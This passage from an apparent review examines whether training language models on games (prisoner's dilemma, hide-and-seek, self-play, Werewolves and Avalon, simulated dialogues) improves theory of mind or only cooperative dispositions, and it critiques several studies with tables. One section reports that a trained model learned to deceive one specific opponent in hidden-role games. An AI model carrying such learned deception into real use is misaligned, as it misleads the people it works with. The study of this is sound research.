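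Lore and colleagues argue that the tuned model did more than imitate its training data, and its results in new contexts give some support for this. In all twelve new combinations, its cooperation rate was between those of the small and large models. In the sport context, the large model always defected except in prisoner's delight, so the tuned model must have moved towards defection. In the public goods game, however, it gave more. Training therefore seems to have made the model's choices depend more on the social setting, roughly as the large model's did, rather than making it more or less cooperative across the board.

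That is real transfer, and it may involve some understanding of people, since friends and sporting rivals do behave differently. But the model could also have learned to cooperate when the description sounds friendly and defect when it sounds competitive. The small model had already learned the relevant words, so fine-tuning may only have made them affect its choice.

The test with new payoffs doesn't help decide between these explanations, because its "new games" were the old games with every payoff doubled. Doubling the payoffs doesn't change the best response in any of them. In the stag hunt from the first section, for example, cooperating is still the better choice only if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. A player who understood the game would make the same choice in both versions, and so would a player who ignored the numbers.

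The October version lists cooperation rates scenario by scenario but doesn't average them by game. Doing so gives these figures:

| Game | What pays a self-interested player | Average cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defecting | 72 |
| Prisoner's delight | Always cooperating | 74 |
| Stag hunt | Doing the same as the other player | 71 |
| Snowdrift | Doing the opposite of the other player | 71 |

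A gap of two points between the prisoner's dilemma and prisoner's delight is tiny, because the two games call for opposite moves. A model that nearly ignores the payoffs could therefore also give stable answers after doubling. The averages don't prove that the model ignores them, because the payoffs could raise cooperation in some contexts and lower it in others. Lore and colleagues also wanted a player that balances incentives against the social setting, not one that maximises its score, and many people would cooperate with a friend in all four games. Still, it is hard to credit a model with strategic understanding if its cooperation rate barely depends on the game.

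In the public goods game, the small model gave 5.49 on average, the tuned model 5.92 and the large model 7 every time. With 300 runs per model, the increase of 0.43 is very unlikely to be chance, and it closes 28 per cent of the gap to the large model. But giving loses points in a standard public goods game whatever the others do, so the increase shows greater generosity, or closer imitation of a generous model, rather than better prediction of the other players' choices. Lore and colleagues acknowledge that higher donations may not reflect more sophisticated strategic thinking. They attribute the increase to greater awareness of the friendly setting, which the small model learned from the large one.

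### Rewards for moral conduct

In a 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues trained a model using reinforcement learning with explicitly moral rewards, rather than having it copy a teacher. The model played a repeated social dilemma against opponents with fixed strategies and opponents that learned, and was then tested on other two-player games with a table of payoffs. Some rewards were utilitarian, based on the outcome for everyone, and others were deontological, based on whether the model followed a moral rule.

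A model can earn rewards like these without predicting anything. Suppose the reward is the total number of points both players get, using the payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma in the first section:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating earns more whatever the opponent does, so the model should always cooperate and has no reason to learn about its opponent. Avoiding a penalty for defecting against someone who has just cooperated isn't much harder. The model can read the opponent's last move in the prompt, or it can avoid the penalty by always cooperating.

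A habit of cooperating would also look like successful transfer in many other games. With the stag hunt payoffs, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 2 otherwise, so a model that always cooperates still gets the highest possible reward. *MoralReason* (2025), a later study of moral fine-tuning, accepts that the model trained by Tennant and colleagues carried its moral framework over to similar games. But it argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make generalisation difficult to prove.

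If training makes a model more cooperative but no better at judging its opponents, selfish players should be able to exploit it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. The training may still have succeeded, since its purpose was to make the model behave morally, and moral behaviour can lower a player's payoff. But better theory of mind should make a player harder to exploit, other things being equal.

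*Pedagogical Games*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports much more distant transfer. The researchers fine-tuned a language model only on multiplayer numerical games, with no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with subject matter unrelated to the games. *Pedagogical Games* describes this as evidence that moral rewards can produce cooperative dispositions that transfer.

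Training on repeated public goods games produced the effect, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not. The complexity of the environment also had to suit the model's capability. These conditions make the finding more informative than a single success. The reported "up to 35 per cent" is the best result, not a typical one.

In a reciprocity game, a player has to pay attention to what a particular partner does in order to return cooperation and punish defection. In a public goods game, a model can earn a reward for helping the group by contributing every time. If the transfer came from better understanding of other players, one might expect the reciprocity games to work at least as well. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to avoid actions that leave others worse off, a lesson that applies in many environments, while a rule about answering a partner's last move is useless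 without a partner. This is speculative, and the games may have differed in other ways that mattered.

A model could also take fewer harmful actions because it takes fewer actions overall, so measuring whether it still achieves its goals would be as important as counting harmful actions. Even if it does achieve them, avoiding harm is different from inferring what someone believes or wants. For example, a model could reliably refuse to steal from a character without being able to predict how the character would respond to a theft.

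### Two sets of values, one set of beliefs

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked solutions to a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They asked the models for expectations as well as choices, which gives a clearer view of what this kind of training changes.

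One copy learned to maximise its own expected points. The other learned to follow a theory from economics called *homo moralis*, which is based on Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Both follow the same formula:

utility = (1 − κ) × *U*(*x*, *ŷ*) + κ × *U*(*x*, *x*)

*U*(*x*, *ŷ*) is the average number of points a player gets by using strategy *x* against an opponent expected to play *ŷ*. *U*(*x*, *x*) is the average if the opponent also uses *x*. The self-interested agent has κ = 0, so only *U*(*x*, *ŷ*) counts. The moral agent has κ = 0.5, which weights the two equally.

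In one example from the paper, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. Every solution assumes that the opponent cooperates 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after the other player cooperates and 11 per cent after the other player defects. Cooperating first therefore earns 47.2 points on average (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34), and defecting first earns 43.7 (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38).

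A player is equally likely to move first or second, so a full strategy has to cover both positions. These are the values of two strategies that start by cooperating:

| Strategy when moving second | Points against the expected opponent | Points against the same strategy | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Copy the first player's move | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

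The self-interested agent should choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second, although both expect the same behaviour from the opponent. Training was therefore meant to make them differ only in their values. The three expected rates stay the same in all the training examples, whatever the payoffs, so the models get no practice in predicting what a particular opponent will do.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues tested the agents on six versions of this game and on two games not in the training data. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to return part of the gain. In the ultimatum game, the first player either splits the points equally or makes an unequal offer, which the second player can accept or reject. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with 112 people. In each cell, the first number is how often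 the player made the choice, and the second is how often it expected the other player to make it.

| Choice (own rate / expected rate, %) | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30 / 33 | 97 / 53 | 100 / 50 | 98 / 85 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 / 28 | 98 / 67 | 0 / 50 | 89 / 80 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 / 11 | 2 / 33 | 0 / 46 | 6 / 17 |
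| Trust game: invest | 44 / 42 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 55 | 99 / 81 |
| Trust game: return part of the gain | 33 / 28 | 95 / 64 | 55 / 44 | 88 / 72 |
| Ultimatum game: split equally | 51 / 50 | 96 / 61 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 93 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal offer | 91 / 83 | 92 / 63 | 56 / 41 | 49 / 47 |

The training clearly changed how the models played. GPT-4o almost always returned cooperation in the dilemma, while the self-interested agent never did. But a shortcut could have produced this, much as in the story-training studies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested second player always does better by defecting, so the second player's part of the answer is the same in all 400 solutions and only the first move varies. The researchers also included many examples in which cooperating first was best, because these distinguish self-interest from other motives, such as a dislike of falling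 behind.

In the test, the self-interested agent cooperated first and defected second in every run of all six versions, as an agent that had memorised that pattern would have done. Defecting first would have earned more in all six versions under the agent's own stated expectations, and in five under the expectations used in training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues also identify the first move as an error and suggest that the mix of training examples caused it.

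The trust game is a good test of whether the agent had learned to pursue its own interest, because the second player's decision is almost identical to one in the training game. The player gets more by keeping the whole gain than by returning part of it, but the agent returned part of it 55 per cent of the time. Self-interest also can't explain why the agent did so more often when keeping everything earned it 90 points (82, 66 and 82 per cent of the time in three versions) than when it earned 80 (40, 24 and 36 per cent).

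In the ultimatum game, training made the self-interested agent less self-interested as a second player. It never accepted the least generous offer, even though accepting gave it 15 points and refusing gave it 10. Untrained GPT-4o accepted that offer 54 per cent of the time. A limit of 20 characters on replies may explain some of these mistakes. If the limit applied to the tuned agents as well as to GPT-4o, they had no room to write out the calculations they had been trained on.

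The agent's first move in the ultimatum game was sensible given its prediction of the other player, but the prediction was wrong. In the version with the least generous offer, the agent predicted that the other player would accept an unequal split 31 per cent of the time. At that rate, proposing one would earn 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10 = 33 points on average, less than the safe 50 from an equal split. But people accepted that offer 81 per cent of the time, so the unequal proposal would have earned an average of 71 points.

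### What happened to the models' expectations

The table of choices and expectations also lets us check whether the models' predictions improved. The next table compares what each player expected with what people actually did and with what the player itself did, giving the average gap over the seven choices.

| | Gap from people's choices (points) | Gap from own choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
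| GPT-4o | 24 | 34 |
| Self-interested agent | 22 | 37 |
| Moral agent | 40 | 11 |

The self-interested agent predicted people's behaviour about as badly as GPT-4o did. It also hadn't learned the expectations in its training data. In the three situations, those expectations put the chance of cooperation in the dilemma at 33, 28 and 11 per cent, but the agent predicted 50, 50 and 46 per cent, which is close to an uninformed guess.

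The moral agent became much worse at predicting human behaviour, but its predictions moved close to its own choices. In the ultimatum game, it accepted 67 per cent of the most generous unequal offers and 2 per cent of the least generous, and predicted that the other player would accept 63 and 5 per cent. It seems to have based its predictions on its own behaviour. The training may have encouraged this, because half of the moral formula calculates what would happen if the opponent used the same strategy as the agent. A model could easily learn from this to predict that the real opponent will use that strategy too.

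The moral agent's expectation that its opponent would choose as it did is understandable, because people's expectations also resembled their own choices, although people were right about one another, and because the instructions didn't say who the opponent was. Against a copy of itself, the moral agent's expectations would have been fairly accurate, and far better than GPT-4o's would have been against another GPT-4o. But the agent had no information that would justify assuming an opponent like itself. Training made its choices and expectations more consistent with each other, but didn't give it a better way to tell what kind of player it faced.

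Lu, Dhanda and colleagues also fitted their utility formula to the agents' choices, with extra terms for disliking unequal outcomes. The moral agent's estimated κ was 0.41, close to the 0.5 used in training and far above GPT-4o's 0.05. The self-interested agent's κ should have been zero, but it rose to 0.17. The researchers say that the formula summarises behaviour and doesn't recover a model's true preferences. With that caveat, the fit supports their claim that a small dataset can shift a model towards chosen values, though it worked better for the moral agent than for the self-interested one.

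Simple instructions had not achieved this. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates whether it was told to be self-interested or moral. However, the instructions contained no formula or worked examples, while the training data contained 400 detailed solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is necessary. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were trained to reason, already played much like a self-interested agent, with cooperation close to zero in nearly every situation and low expectations of the other player.

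### Beyond the games

The two agents also differed in situations unlike a prisoner's dilemma. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues asked them about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or hit a larger number of pedestrians. The agents' answers to the first set of questions barely differed. Both always chose saving the pedestrians as the moral option, as GPT-4o did before training. Their average ratings for saving more lives were 100 out of 100, except for one of 99.8.

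The agents did differ on a second set of questions. The self-interested agent became less willing to buy a car that saves the most lives when a family member might be a passenger, while the moral agent's willingness stayed the same. This is a better sign of transfer, since each agent behaved roughly as its values would suggest in an unfamiliar setting. But the agents only had to say what they would buy, which doesn't involve predicting what anyone else would do.

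The results for a market with two competing firms are more puzzling. When the instructions emphasised competition, the self-interested agent charged the standard competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, and the moral agent charged significantly less. When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, both agents charged more than the competitive price. The moral agent still charged the least, and untrained GPT-4o charged the most.

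A firm that followed the moral formula should be more inclined to charge high prices than a self-interested firm. The formula gives half its weight to what a firm would earn if the other firm did the same, and two firms earn more when both charge a high price than when both charge a low one. The moral agent charged low prices instead, so it wasn't applying the reasoning it had learned. Some other change seems to have carried over to the new domain, perhaps a general association between morality and treating customers fairly.

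The fine-tuned model also did better on tests of social bias, resistance to requests designed to get around safety rules, and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its factual accuracy hardly changed. The training data included none of these tasks, and they depend very little on inferring another player's beliefs. Fine-tuning on a few hundred games can evidently affect a model's behavior widely, so it is risky to attribute any particular improvement to better theory of mind.

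### Telling a disposition from an inference

A player's choice in a social dilemma depends on what it values and what it expects the other players to do. Fine-tuning can change a model's disposition to cooperate or its ability to predict other players, and we can't tell which from the cooperation rate alone.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why. Suppose a player expects the opponent to cooperate with probability *p*, and values each of the opponent's points at *w* of its own. Cooperating costs the player 1 + *p* points on average and gives the opponent 4 − *p* more. The player should therefore cooperate if

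*w* > (1 + *p*) / (4 − *p*).

With *w* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.56 and the player defects. Raising *w* to 0.7 makes the player care more about the opponent, so it cooperates. Lowering *p* to 0.5 instead also makes it cooperate, because the right-hand side falls to 0.43. An observer who sees only the move can't tell whether *w* or *p* changed.

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) proposes testing a model's beliefs about other players, its evaluation of possible actions, and its final choice separately. Running such a test before and after fine-tuning could show which of these changed. The expectations that Lu, Dhanda and colleagues collected provide some of this evidence, and they suggest that the training mainly affected evaluation and choice.

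A model may not act on the expectations it states, as the rock-paper-scissors results showed. Varying the opponent avoids this problem. In a repeated stag hunt, a stronger disposition to cooperate should raise a model's cooperation with everyone, including players who always defect, whereas a better ability to read opponents should raise cooperation with reliable partners and lower it with unreliable ones. If a model cooperated 60 per cent of the time with both kinds of player before training, and 90 and 30 per cent of the time afterwards, its average would still be 60 per cent, and a study that reported only the average would miss the improvement.

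Adapting to an opponent is a necessary part of theory of mind in games like these, but it doesn't prove that a model has it either, because a simple learning program can also adapt. None of the cooperation rates or harm counts from these studies isolates this ability. The studies do show that training can spread a disposition surprisingly far, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the training game, the model and the new situation.

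Training can also target inference more directly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) studied games in which players have hidden roles and must work out from public discussion who is on which side. They found that reinforcement fine-tuning was particularly effective at improving what they call social reading, which includes inferring roles, updating beliefs over time and predicting other players' decisions. Being generous or selfish is not enough to identify a lying player in these games.

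## Training against opponents: better play, prediction and belief

A disposition to cooperate doesn't help in hide-and-seek, because one player's gain is always the other's loss and an observant opponent can exploit any fixed habit. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues used a two-choice version of the game to test what training against opponents improves. They separately measured how many points a model won, how well it predicted the opponent's next move, and how well it reported what the opponent believed.

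### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

In each of 50 rounds, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Total scores run from −50 to +50, and a player who chooses by coin toss every round averages zero against any opponent.

The opponents are computer programs. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one (Q-learning) gradually favours whichever choice has paid off, and one (win-stay, lose-shift) repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost. The others model the player they face. ToM0 estimates how likely the player is to choose 1 and responds to that. ToM1 takes into account that the player may be estimating its choices in the same way, ToM2 that the player may be reasoning like ToM0 or ToM1, and so on up to ToM5. Sohail and colleagues had to infer a player's strategy from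 its moves, but here the researchers can read the opponent's belief about the player, and the probability of its next move, directly from the program.

A player who models the opponent would use past moves to forecast the probability that the opponent chooses 1, work out the best response to that forecast, and play it. The payoff tests only the end of this chain. Suppose the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.9 and the model is the seeker, so it should choose 1 whenever its forecast is above one half:

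| Forecast | Squared error | Seeker's move | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.8 |

The forecast of 0.55 is very inaccurate but loses no points. Conversely, if the true probability is 0.52, a forecast of 0.48 is nearly perfect but still leads to the wrong move, which loses only 0.08 points on average.

Xie and colleagues scored forecasts and belief reports by their average squared error, and compared the results with the score from always answering 0.5. An error of 0.01 means that answers were typically off by about 0.1.

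### Training on moves

The first experiment used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from its own matches against the three simple programs and ToM0 to ToM2. The target answer was the move that would beat the opponent's move in that round, with no probabilities or beliefs.

Before training, the model averaged −13.5 points as seeker and −14.4 as hider against ToM2. After training, it averaged +2.3 and −1.2. These are large gains, but they only brought the model to about the level of tossing a coin, which over 20 matches gives an average within about 3 points of zero 95 per cent of the time. A model that had only become less predictable would show the same gains. The training may have encouraged random play, because the opponent's move can't be known in advance and the best fit to the target answers is to choose each option about as often as it turns out to be right.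 Against an opponent that is hard to predict, that is nearly a coin toss.

The trained model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider against GPT-5.4, which was not among its training opponents. When the trained model hid, GPT-5.4 matched its choice in about 65 per cent of rounds. Either GPT-5.4 found a pattern in the model's moves, or both models happened to favour the same choices.

Xie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for predicting the opponent's move and responding correctly. These are the average scores after 600 updates:

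| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Biased random | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Q-learning | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| ToM0 to ToM5 (range) | −1.8 to +1.0 | −2.2 to +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Beating an opponent that plays win-stay, lose-shift takes no understanding of beliefs, because the last result determines its next move. In one condition, an untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48 against this opponent in all 20 matches. Against the six opponents that model the player, all twelve averages are within the range expected from coin-tossing. Between updates 100 and 600, the hider's score rose from 25.1 to 33.4 against win-stay, lose-shift and fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4. The researchers had no matching scores from before the reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how much the training helped.

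Training on moves did little to improve the model's forecasts or its reports of the opponent's beliefs. In a test on six short matches, a version trained to write out its strategy as well as its move had a forecast error of 0.131, down from 0.168, but always answering 0.5 gave an error of only 0.052. Its belief reports had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for always answering 0.5. Further training that included the opponents' beliefs reduced the model's error only to 0.015. Always answering 0.5 is hard to beat on this measure because the opponents' beliefs were typically within about 0.1 of 0.5, but a model that tracked those beliefs should still have done better.

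### Training on probabilities

Qwen2.5-7B predicted opponents' moves much better when Xie and colleagues trained it to state the probability of the next move. They used 240 ten-round matches against ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, in which a separate program, not the model, made the player's moves. The prompt described the opponent's type and settings. On 60 new matches, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Before training, the model did worse than the constant prediction, which ignores the history and had an error of 0.059.

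This is real skill at predicting opponents, but it need not involve reasoning about their beliefs. The opponents' settings never changed, so the model could have learned, for each of the three programs, a separate formula that turns past moves into a probability. Another copy, trained to report the opponent's full internal state as well (between 2 and 37 numbers), had a forecast error of 0.098. But the longer answers made that task harder in other ways, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether tracking the state helps.

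Xie and colleagues next tested whether the model needed the description of its opponent. Withholding it on a later set of matches raised the model's error more than fourfold. They then trained two copies of the model for 200 more updates on the same matches, giving one copy the description every time and the other only half the time.

| Model | Error with description | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
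| After the original training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Further training, description always present | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Further training, description present half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Hiding the description in half of the training examples cut the error by 32 per cent when the description was missing and did not increase it when the description was available. The improvement came from forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2, while forecasts of ToM0 got worse. Forecasts of ToM2 were still not clearly better than the constant. A model that can't tell which opponent it faces may learn a compromise that fits some opponents better than others.

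Rewarding accurate forecasts through reinforcement learning worked badly. After 120 updates, the model's forecast error was 0.117, compared with 0.078 for the constant forecast. Its forecast, stated best response and move agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time, so its answers would have looked coherent even though they started from a poor prediction.

### Using a belief and inferring one

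A 7-billion-parameter model may be too small for this, so Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 similar matches, without training it, and varied the information in the prompt.

When the prompt contained the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4's forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability on 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules or the opponent's type, its forecast error over 24 matches was 0.064. When it was asked to state the opponent's belief first, the error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its belief reports had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 error from always guessing the same value.

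In another test, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's own belief report with the correct belief. The model then chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3 per cent), up from 36 (66.7 per cent). Beliefs taken from other matches led to significantly worse choices than correct beliefs did, so the content of the belief mattered and not just its presence in the prompt.

However, the supplied belief almost reveals the right move. If the opponent is hiding and expects the model to choose 1, it tends to choose 0, so the model should seek at 0. If the opponent is seeking and expects 1, it tends to choose 1, so the model should hide at 0. In both roles, the right move is the one the opponent doesn't expect. A model needs only this rule to use a correct belief, but to infer the belief, it must work out how the opponent has learned from every earlier round.

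The histories contained useful information, since a model trained on the same kind of match had a forecast error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. But that model had practised on these particular programs, while GPT-5.4 had to work out an unfamiliar learning rule from at most nine rounds. The study didn't test people, who might do no better, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is unusually bad at inference. Using a belief was much easier than inferring one in this game, which is a good reason to be careful with any test whose prompt supplies the belief.

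These results all come from one game with two choices, where very different beliefs often lead to the same move. Some tests used only six matches, and the researchers generally ran each kind of training once, so another run might give different results. They also haven't tested the models that forecast best in live play, where each move changes what the opponent learns.

### Self-play across games

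Several groups have trained models through self-play, in which one model plays every role and learns from the result. Its opponent improves along with it, so a trick that beats one fixed opponent should stop working. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, the same poker game and a simple negotiation game.

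Both studies tested the models on other games. They also tested models trained only on noughts and crosses, which makes for an informative comparison:

| Held-out game | Before training | Noughts and crosses only | All three games | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Hanabi (points out of 6) | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.21 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Leduc poker (average result) | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.49 | Yuan and colleagues |
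| Connect Four, weaker opponent (average result) | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.60 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Snake (% won) | 7.8 | 28.1 | 31.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Pig Dice (% won) | 0.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Truth and Deception (% won) | 49.6 | 79.9 | 84.0 | Liu and colleagues |

In noughts and crosses, both players see the whole board, so neither can hold a false belief about it. Yet training on this game alone produced about 70 per cent of the gain in Hanabi and 88 per cent of the gain in Truth and Deception. Most of what carried over must therefore be a more general skill than reasoning about other players' minds, such as planning ahead or reliably giving a legal answer.

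There is direct evidence for the second of these. In Hanabi, the model lost the game if its answer ran too long. When Yuan and colleagues trained on noughts and crosses without a penalty for long answers, the model lost 27 per cent of its larger Hanabi games this way, compared with 14 per cent with the penalty. In the other study, the ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B won 97.6 per cent of Pig Dice games and 75.5 per cent of Truth and Deception games without any game training. The base model probably scored very low more because it had trouble following instructions than because it lacked strategy.

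The paper reports a gain of 28.7 points in poker, which looks bigger than it is because zero on that scale is the worst result in the study. The trained model still lost on average. Its opponent plays close to the equilibrium strategy, so understanding the opponent's habits could not win money from it in the long run. The model made fewer mistakes, which is useful, but the test does not reward adapting to a particular opponent.

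Neither study measured how well the models predicted other players' moves or beliefs. As evidence of "intent recognition", Yuan and colleagues quote reasoning traces such as "Maybe they want me to play this card?" A few selected traces can't show whether such reasoning became more common with training, or whether it was correct. The Hanabi prompt also gives the partner's beliefs about each of its own cards, so the model doesn't need to infer them. The model was tested with a copy of itself as its partner, which would share any private convention about what a hint means.

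Self-play also improved the models on problems with no opponent, raising the base Qwen3-4B model's average score on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits that the games reward, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. These habits would also help in many games, which is another reason not to credit the gains to theory of mind.

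### Hidden-role games

Games with secret teams seem more promising, because players can hardly win without working out who is lying. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three of them, including Werewolves, where villagers must find the killers among them. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then learned from wins and losses, playing one seat against a team run by the larger Gemma-3-27B. These are its win rates against Gemma:

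| Qwen3-4B | Trained games (%) | Held-out games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| After imitation | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| After 180 updates | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| After 240 updates | 85.6 | 44.7 |
| Second run, 180 updates | 81.4 | 38.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 54.4 per cent was measured at the point in the main run where held-out results were best, so it is probably too high. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training, all stopped at a fixed point, averaged 45.8 per cent, about 6 points above imitation alone. Some skill seems to carry over to new hidden-role games, but less than the headline figure suggests, and too much training can erase it.

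These results also make the case for self-play less clear. Yuan and colleagues found that training against a fixed opponent generalised badly, and their poker specialist lost every game of noughts and crosses afterwards, which suggests that it had stopped giving legal moves. A fixed opponent worked best in the study by He and colleagues. Their self-play version reached 42.8 per cent on the held-out games and then broke down, writing until it hit the length limit.

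He and colleagues didn't ask the models who they thought was lying, but the votes give some indication. In the held-out games, the share of the majority team's votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 47 per cent after imitation to 64 per cent after 180 updates. Part of this rise is probably due to better teamwork, because a team that shares information and follows its best-informed member will vote more accurately even if no player has become better at spotting a liar. Players talk before they vote, and the trained model more often called for a vote against a named player. In Werewolves, the villager who secretly learns other players' roles revealed these findings 63 per cent of the time, up from 35.

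The majority team's win rate also rose against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent absent from training, from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent. The hidden team's win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen, so the model had apparently learned how to deceive Gemma specifically.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured inference directly. They first rewarded models only for winning, in six hidden-role games, and found no reliable improvement. This may be because, unlike He and colleagues, they didn't start with imitation. When they trained separate models for four roles in Avalon, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin's team can win at the end by naming Merlin, a secret member of the other team, so rewarding the Assassin for winning is close to rewarding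 it for correct inference.

They then had models read part of a game and rewarded them for correctly naming the hidden teams. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 per cent in Werewolf, where all four repeat runs improved. In Avalon, the trained model did better with more evidence, scoring 71 per cent after the first mission and 85 per cent after the second, whereas before training its accuracy had fallen from 58 to 48 per cent. Avalon always has more good players than evil ones, so a model could gain a few points by calling more players good, but that wouldn't explain why its accuracy rose between missions. This is the clearest case of training that improved inference about other players, although the models were trained and tested on the same games.

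## Whether the gains reach conversation and social conduct

Training a model to name liars more accurately doesn't necessarily make it treat people better, for example by explaining what they don't know or respecting what they want. Many users would care more about this second kind of improvement. A model can infer a belief correctly and then fail to use it, as Llama 2 failed to use its own predictions in rock-paper-scissors. Practice in conversation doesn't necessarily raise scores on belief questions either, because a model can be helpful to people without inferring what they believe or want.

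### Answering and acting

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model has to make a character hold a specified belief, rather than report what the character believes. It does this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without verbal persuasion. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model could put the clock there while she watches, send her out, and then move it. Harder goals combine up to three such beliefs, some of them second-order.

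For each goal, the researchers also generated a story in which the goal comes about, and asked the model questions about every part of it. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief:

| Model | Answered every question correctly (%) | Brought about the beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
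| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

The model with the best question scores had the worst results when it had to act. GPT-5 also succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks where it had got at least one question wrong. Acting requires planning, since every belief has to hold at the same time, so the low scores in the last column may reflect poor planning more than a failure to use beliefs. Either way, the question scores are a poor measure of what these models can do. A group of 40 people who had first passed two simple tasks scored between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their results varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

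### Learning from an assistant that sees the user's state

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained models on conversation and then tested both their conduct and their answers to belief questions. In its simulations, a language model plays a user with a fixed persona and a changing record of mood, concerns and goals. An assistant called the Oracle reads this record before it replies. If a student asks for a revision timetable and the record shows that she is afraid of failing, the Oracle can take her fear into account even though she hasn't mentioned it.

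A smaller model then learns to reproduce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone. It can pick up clues that tend to accompany a state of mind, but it can't recover a state that leaves no trace in the text. If half the users who write a certain message are anxious and half are busy, the best it can learn is the Oracle's mix of replies to the two groups. The training set had 3,312 dialogue examples and 4,932 question-answer pairs about simulated users, such as their preferences.

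The first tests measured personalisation, the use of what a person has revealed earlier. On PrefEval, which checks whether replies follow a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 23.4 to 56.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 24.5 to 65.4. OLMo-3-7B gained 26.6 points. All three also improved by 5.6 to 13.6 points on two multiple-choice tests of memory for a user's profile.

The theory-of-mind results were less consistent. The table gives changes in percentage points. On BigToM, a model scores only if it answers both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly, so a habit of calling characters mistaken would not raise its score.

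| Model | ToMi | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +2.2 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at following users' preferences and worse at predicting what characters would believe and do. An experiment that trained Llama on each half of the data separately is even more informative:

| Llama's training | Theory-of-mind average (%) | Replies that follow preferences (%) | Multiple-choice memory test (%) |
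|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Dialogues only | 46.3 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
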